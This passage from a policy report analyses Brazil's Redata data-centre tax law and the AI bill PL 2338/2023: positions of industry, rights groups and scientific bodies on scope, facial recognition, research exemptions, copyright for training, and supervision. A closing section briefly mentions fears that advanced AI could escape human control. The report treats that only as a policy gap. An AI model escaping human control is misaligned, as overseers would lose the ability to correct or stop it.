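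The group's main criticism is that it had neither seen nor heard of any study behind the bill's numbers. In its conclusion, the group goes further and claims an "absence of studies", which does not follow, since the government might have had an unpublished one. Still, the numbers need explaining. The bill capped water use at 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so it could consume almost 44 million litres, or about 17 Olympic swimming pools. That may be trivial beside a large river but serious in a dry part of the Northeast, where the group sees the best supply of wind and solar power.

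Santos and colleagues want limits on energy and water use, with priority for regions that have a proven surplus of renewable power. Data centres should have closed-loop water cooling, which reuses the same water, and publish figures that outsiders can audit. Fossil-fuel generators should run only in emergencies, under explicit limits. Before joining the scheme, a company would need experts to approve a plan setting out the cost of its tax breaks and its effects on jobs, the environment and local infrastructure. The company would be audited at least once a year and could lose benefits if it broke its promises.

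The existing regulators for telecoms, energy and water could share this work, but the group also wants Brazil to start discussing a regulatory agency for information technology. The suggestion is notable because the society's AI plan warns against duplicated regulation. It is consistent with the society's old opposition to a professional council, because an agency could supervise data centres without deciding who may work as a programmer.

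Companies in the scheme must invest in Brazil 2% of the value of their tax-favoured equipment. The group's most important request for researchers is that a substantial part of this money go to SINAPAD, the public supercomputing network. Even if SINAPAD received all of it, companies would have to buy R$95 billion of equipment to fund one machine like the PBIA's supercomputer. The money could upgrade and connect existing centres, but it could not replace a public budget.

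In August 2026, 35 business associations from the technology industry and its allies signed Brasscom's *Carta aberta ao Congresso Nacional pela aprovação do Redata*, an open letter urging Congress to approve Redata. It cites an FGV estimate that a single AI data centre could bring R$25 billion of investment and about 1,860 permanent jobs, or more than R$13 million per permanent job. The estimate provides no basis for setting the investment requirement at 2% or the water limit at 0.05 litres. The signatories also asked for access to natural gas and nuclear power, because data centres run around the clock.

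The Senate passed the bill at the start of September after changing its rules on imports and energy. It classed the changes as matters of drafting, so the bill did not have to return to the Chamber. Queiroz (2026), in *Redata vai à sanção com mudanças que abrem disputas*, reports that Senate staff had doubts about that classification. Lula signed the law on 15 September. The government expected it to cost R$5.2 billion in lost taxes in 2026 and R$1 billion in each of the next two years (Senado Federal, *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers*, 2026).

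The final law requires data centres to use electricity from renewable or low-emission sources (Câmara dos Deputados, *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*). At least 10% of the computing services from the tax-favoured equipment must go to the domestic market, research institutions or public bodies. Companies can avoid this duty by investing 10% of the equipment's value in research and development, on top of the compulsory 2%. This investment could be more valuable to researchers than the computing services. If companies chose this option and all the money went to SINAPAD, the 10% investment on about R$16 billion of equipment would pay for the supercomputer. At least 40% of the compulsory 2% must go to digital projects in the North, Northeast and Centre-West, which fits the working group's wish to reduce regional inequalities.

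No company could yet use the scheme in late November. The law does not define which energy sources qualify, as Jornal de Brasília's *Redata aguarda regras sobre energia e importação após sanção de Lula* (2026) pointed out, so a decree has to set the detailed rules. On 6 November a minister said that the decree was practically finished and would come out after Lula's trip to the COP31 climate summit. On 24 November it was still held up because Lula had not decided about natural gas, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data center tax break is stuck in Brasília* (2026). The most valuable tax suspensions were due to expire on 31 December, so companies stand to lose most of the benefit if the delay continues. The delay also means that the government could still adopt the working group's recommendations, which are largely about the detailed rules.

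## Where the society stands among industry, rights groups and other scientists

The Brazilian debate is over the AI bill, as hardly anyone opposes more scholarships or faster computers. The SBC has published no known assessment of the Senate's text, so its 2024 plan gives only a rough idea of where the society stands.

### How much should the law cover?

Software and business associations such as ABES, Brasscom and camara-e.net want to confine the law's duties to high-risk uses. In late 2024 Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, also counted the industry confederation CNI, Google and Meta among those resisting the bill. The best argument on this side is that most AI does little harm, and that existing laws deal with much of the harm it does. A shop that uses AI to forecast umbrella sales will not become safer by documenting the software, and if it misuses customers' data, the LGPD applies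 anyway.

Rights groups want a few rights to apply whatever an AI system's level of risk. Article 5 of the bill gives people the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, to have their personal data protected, and to have unlawful bias corrected. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposes adding a right to refuse the use of one's personal data for training AI. The LGPD already gives people a right to object, but the group argues that this right has hardly worked against companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta, which began training on their users' data by default.

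The two sides disagree less than it seems. In a March 2026 technical note, CGI.br, the internet steering committee, which brings together several sectors of society, observed that the bill places few duties beyond these rights on systems that are not high-risk, general-purpose or generative, and that other laws already require data protection and non-discrimination. Confining the law to high-risk uses would therefore barely reduce the umbrella shop's obligations. Industry could reply that repeating existing rights only duplicates regulation.

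They disagree more sharply over the optional preliminary assessment of a system's risk class. One proposed Senate amendment, summarised by Senado Federal, would have deleted it. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil-society organisations, wants it to be compulsory. Its *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) argues that this would not affect innovation in any way, because the bill exempts research and testing before launch. That claim is too strong, since a start-up would still have to do the assessment before launching.

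CGI.br makes the better argument that the assessment would take little effort. A company would compare its product with the lists of banned and high-risk uses, perhaps on a form supplied by the regulator. The committee also finds it contradictory to base a law on risk but let companies skip assessing their own risks. Both bodies would allow a simpler version for small firms, and the coalition would let regulators exempt those firms.

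The main dispute over bans is about live facial recognition in public places. The bill's police exceptions might allow cameras to find a kidnapped child within minutes. An amendment in the same Senado Federal summary would have removed the ban altogether. CGI.br replies that a camera can only find one wanted person by scanning everyone who passes, and that police cannot switch it on to catch a crime in progress because nobody knows in advance when the crime will happen. The committee cites a count of 495 active police projects in December 2025, potentially covering 87 million people. In Buenos Aires, a system meant to find about 40,000 fugitives was used to obtain personal information on about 10 million people.

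False matches matter too. If a system wrongly flags one face in 1,000, it will produce 100 false alarms a day at a station with 100,000 daily passengers.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede would allow no exceptions for public security, while CGI.br would let regulators create narrow ones later, after public consultation and under a specific law. But the coalition's draft is flawed because it bans the technology only "for public security purposes", a limit the Senate's ban doesn't have. A shopping centre would therefore have more freedom under the coalition's draft than under the Senate text the coalition criticises.

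CGI.br and the coalition both object that several bans apply only to systems built or used "with the purpose of" causing the harm. CGI.br cites Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which users got to produce sexualised images of women and children although its makers had not designed it for that. The coalition would delete the condition, but read literally, its version could outlaw any image generator that someone manages to misuse. CGI.br would instead let regulators ban a system whose developer repeatedly fails to prevent the abuse, which seems fairer and easier to apply. CGI.br also points out that article 13 of the bill bans predicting crimes from personal profiles, while article 14 lists much the same practice as high-risk. Both bodies want the practice taken off the high-risk list and banned.

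The SBC is closer to industry in wanting a "minimal" law that provides legal certainty, but closer to the rights groups in calling for audits and equal performance across populations. It has no known position on the preliminary assessment or facial recognition.

Almost everyone in the debate, including the SBC, wants a flexible law, but they mean different things by it. The SBC wants the law revised periodically, while Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants regulators to be able to add uses to the high-risk category. According to *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (Borges, 2026), Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, wants flexible governance that can keep pace with new technology while keeping people at the centre of decisions. His critics suspect that he means lighter duties, which nobody can check until he publishes his text. *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários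 atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Prado, 2026) quotes the director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil accusing him of hollowing out AI regulation.

### How should the law treat research?

The bill, as quoted by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, does not apply to a system "used in activities of investigation, research, testing and development" before it goes on the market or into service. For example, it would not cover a university team training a model to find tumours, but it would apply once a hospital used the model on patients, even if the university provided it for free.

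Some systems in use can also be regulated more lightly. As CGI.br explains, article 73 directs regulators to create simplified regimes for cases such as public-interest projects and research in the "productive environment" aimed at technological autonomy. Article 67 provides for separate criteria for small firms and start-ups that develop the national technology industry, and article 7 lets regulators adapt the right to an explanation to the size of the operator. The committee approves of these provisions, since a small team cannot afford a compliance department.

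The research cases entered the bill in November 2024, and a critic writing in Brasil de Fato saw them as part of a considerable loosening of the text. The complaint has some merit. A large company could describe much of its ordinary product development as research in the productive environment, so much depends on how strictly the regulators write the rules.

The director of the LNCC, the public laboratory that runs the Santos Dumont supercomputer, is worried about fines. In slides for the Chamber's special committee, Oliveira (2025) pointed out that the 2% revenue cap in article 50 applies only to private companies, so public bodies, including research institutes, have only the R$50 million limit. In theory, a public laboratory with a budget of R$20 million could face a fine 125 times the maximum for a company with R$20 million in revenue.

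He is right about the wording, though the research exemption would cover much of a laboratory's work. The laboratory would be at risk once it put a system into service. Regulators might never impose a penalty near the maximum, but the laboratory's lawyers would still have to allow for one.

Oliveira suggested limiting fines to private entities, or capping an individual's fine at 2% of annual income. The first change would also exempt the police, who run the facial recognition that worries rights groups most. A cap based on a research institution's budget would solve his problem without exempting the police.

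He also argued that nobody can define every boundary of a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of a new product under relaxed rules, and he wanted guidelines like those under the LGPD. Like Virgílio Almeida, he disliked the bill's use of "AI agents" for people and companies. He suggested "AI actors", the term used by the OECD and UNESCO.

The SBC has no known position on the exemption or the fines. The fines could well affect its members, many of whom work at public universities.

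### May developers train on protected works?

Articles 62 to 66 deal with copyright. Silvia Gandelman, who chairs the copyright committee of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, warned in July 2026 that the Chamber was discussing whether to cut all or part of them. Her text in *Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026) includes the articles in full.

Developers would have to publish a summary of the protected works they used, without revealing trade secrets. Rights holders could forbid the use of their works in AI development, and developers who did use them would have to pay. Holders could negotiate alone or collectively, or give permission for free. The price should reflect the developer's size and how far the AI's output competes with the originals.

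Payment is due only to rights holders who live in Brazil or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection. This avoids payments to countries that pay Brazilians nothing, but it could make Brazilian works more expensive to train on than foreign ones. Developers might then leave Brazilian works out, which would work against the SBC's call for AI that serves the country's languages.

Article 63 makes an exception that lets scientific, research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries use text and data mining, in which software analyses large numbers of works, to research and develop AI. They must have lawful access to the works, have no commercial aim, use no more than they need, and not harm the rights holders' economic interests. They must also store copies securely, keep them only as long as necessary, and never display or distribute them.

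The drafting leaves universities unsure whether the exception covers training and whether they must pay for the uses it covers. Article 62 lists mining and training as separate stages of development, but the exception mentions only mining. Under article 64, rights holders cannot forbid uses covered by the exception, but article 65, on payment, does not exclude those uses. Congress presumably meant them to be free of charge and could easily clarify this in the text.

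The exception also excludes institutions linked to a for-profit supplier of AI systems. The SBC wants more applied AI research centres, which depend partly on money from partner companies. If "linked" covers a sponsorship agreement, some of these centres could lose the exception.

Oliveira complained in his slides that he could not train an AI on his own books and papers. As worded, this seems overstated. If he still holds the rights, he can give himself permission, and if a publisher holds them, the exception may cover non-commercial work at his laboratory. His complaint is stronger for commercial work, because he might have to pay a publisher to use publicly funded papers.

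In an April 2024 letter to senators (Pro-Música Brasil, 2024), the cultural sector asked for more than the Senate gave it. It wanted developers to get permission in advance and opposed new exceptions. The basic argument for payment is that developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and should also pay for creative work because it is just as necessary. In *Direito autoral é insumo para a IA generativa e deve ser remunerado*, Menezes and Souza (2026) likewise call copyright an input to generative AI and a safeguard for people who work and create. Margareth Menezes is a singer who became culture minister in 2023. A member of the rights coalition told Brasil de Fato (2024) that many digital artists were already losing work to AI.

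Industry has lobbied in the other direction. A wider rule, proposed in an amendment by Senator Mecias de Jesus, would have allowed text and data mining for AI research or development when the developer had lawful access to the material, and it appears to have included companies. The case for it is that a large model learns a little from each of millions of works, and finding and paying every rights holder could cost more than most of the works are worth to the developer. Without such a rule, a foreign company might also train its model abroad without paying and sell it in Brazil, while its Brazilian competitor had to pay.

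Collective bargaining answers the first objection fairly well, since one agreement can cover a whole catalogue. The second is harder because the articles do not specify whether payment is due for training abroad. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reports that specialists and government representatives at a Senate debate in August 2026 wanted to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, a goal both sides could accept. CGI.br wants the AI law to keep at least a basic set of copyright rules and leave the details for later.

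The SBC has no known position on these articles. It has interests on both sides, since its members write papers and train models, and the society is also a publisher.

### Who should supervise?

CGI.br supports the Senate's decentralised network of regulators and the choice of the ANPD to coordinate it. Sector regulators know their industries; the central bank, for example, already understands credit models better than a new AI office would. But separate regulators can set inconsistent standards, so two companies with similar software could face different tests.

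The rights groups respond to this problem differently. Coalizão Direitos na Rede accepts the sector regulators' leading role, as long as the coordinator keeps their rules consistent. Data Privacy Brasil would take away the regulators' power to set the procedure for algorithmic impact assessments. A common procedure makes sense, because the assessments would otherwise be hard to compare.

The ANPD's role also has a constitutional weakness. In Brazil, only the president may introduce certain bills that give duties to executive bodies, and PL 2338/2023 came from a senator. The government therefore sent Congress PL 6.237/2025. According to CGI.br, this bill would give the ANPD full powers over economic and social activities that have no regulator of their own. CGI.br has offered to serve on CRIA, a proposed regulation and innovation committee.

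Oliveira seems content with the ANPD's existing approach. He said that the data protection rules had not obstructed academic work and that the AI rules should follow the same path.

The SBC AI plan does not name a supervisor. In 2026 the society's data-centre working group suggested discussing an agency for information technology, but did not propose putting it in charge of the AI law. A new agency could hire engineers from the start, but it would take years to set up and might add to the duplication that the plan warns against.

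Any supervisor will also need specialists, a need the SBC's plan overlooks. The Brazilian Academy of Sciences (ABC) comes closer to raising it. Its working group warns in *Recomendações para o avanço da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023) that Brazil lacks a broad enough command of large language models to analyse their results and criticise their applications effectively. Brazil produced fewer than 400 computing PhDs in 2016. The United States produces about 1,800 a year, and by 2021 around 19% of them, or about 340 people, specialised in AI. That is close to Brazil's 2016 total for all of computing.

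Like the SBC, the academy fears dependence on foreign companies and the loss of researchers to better-paid jobs abroad. It adds that Brazilian researchers should be able to critically examine what corporations offer. The need for this scrutiny gives Congress a reason to fund training even if it cares more about protecting the public than building a national AI industry.

### Extreme risks

Some AI researchers worry that advanced systems could escape human control or help someone carry out a mass attack. The Brazilian positions described here pay little attention to these risks. The CGI.br note and the paper on risk classes by Coalizão Direitos na Rede concentrate on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and sexual abuse, and neither discusses loss of control or mass attacks. The SBC's plan mentions ethical and social risks, but the society has no known position on extreme ones.

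The Academia Brasileira de Ciências comes closest to warning about losing control of AI. In a passage on electricity, it says AI in the energy sector could fail severely and unexpectedly, because people find it hard to follow how learning algorithms reach their results. It also worries that AI is concentrating power in a few countries, organisations and people. Neither warning is about losing control, but the first describes one of the technical problems behind that fear.

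The bill has a "systemic risk" category for general-purpose and generative models. The definition, as quoted by Data Privacy Brasil, covers possible adverse effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights. A mass attack would surely qualify, since life is a fundamental right. But the definition does not mention attacks or loss of control, so developers would have to test for them only if a regulator decided to require it.

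Two of the bill's exemptions matter more for extreme risks than for everyday ones. The research exemption appears to cover a powerful model while its developer is still testing it, although an accident at that stage could also harm people outside the laboratory. The other exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence, so the bill's ban on autonomous weapons may not apply to the armed forces at all. Data Privacy Brasil wants defence systems to respect due process and the law's principles, but even that would not clearly extend the ban to them.
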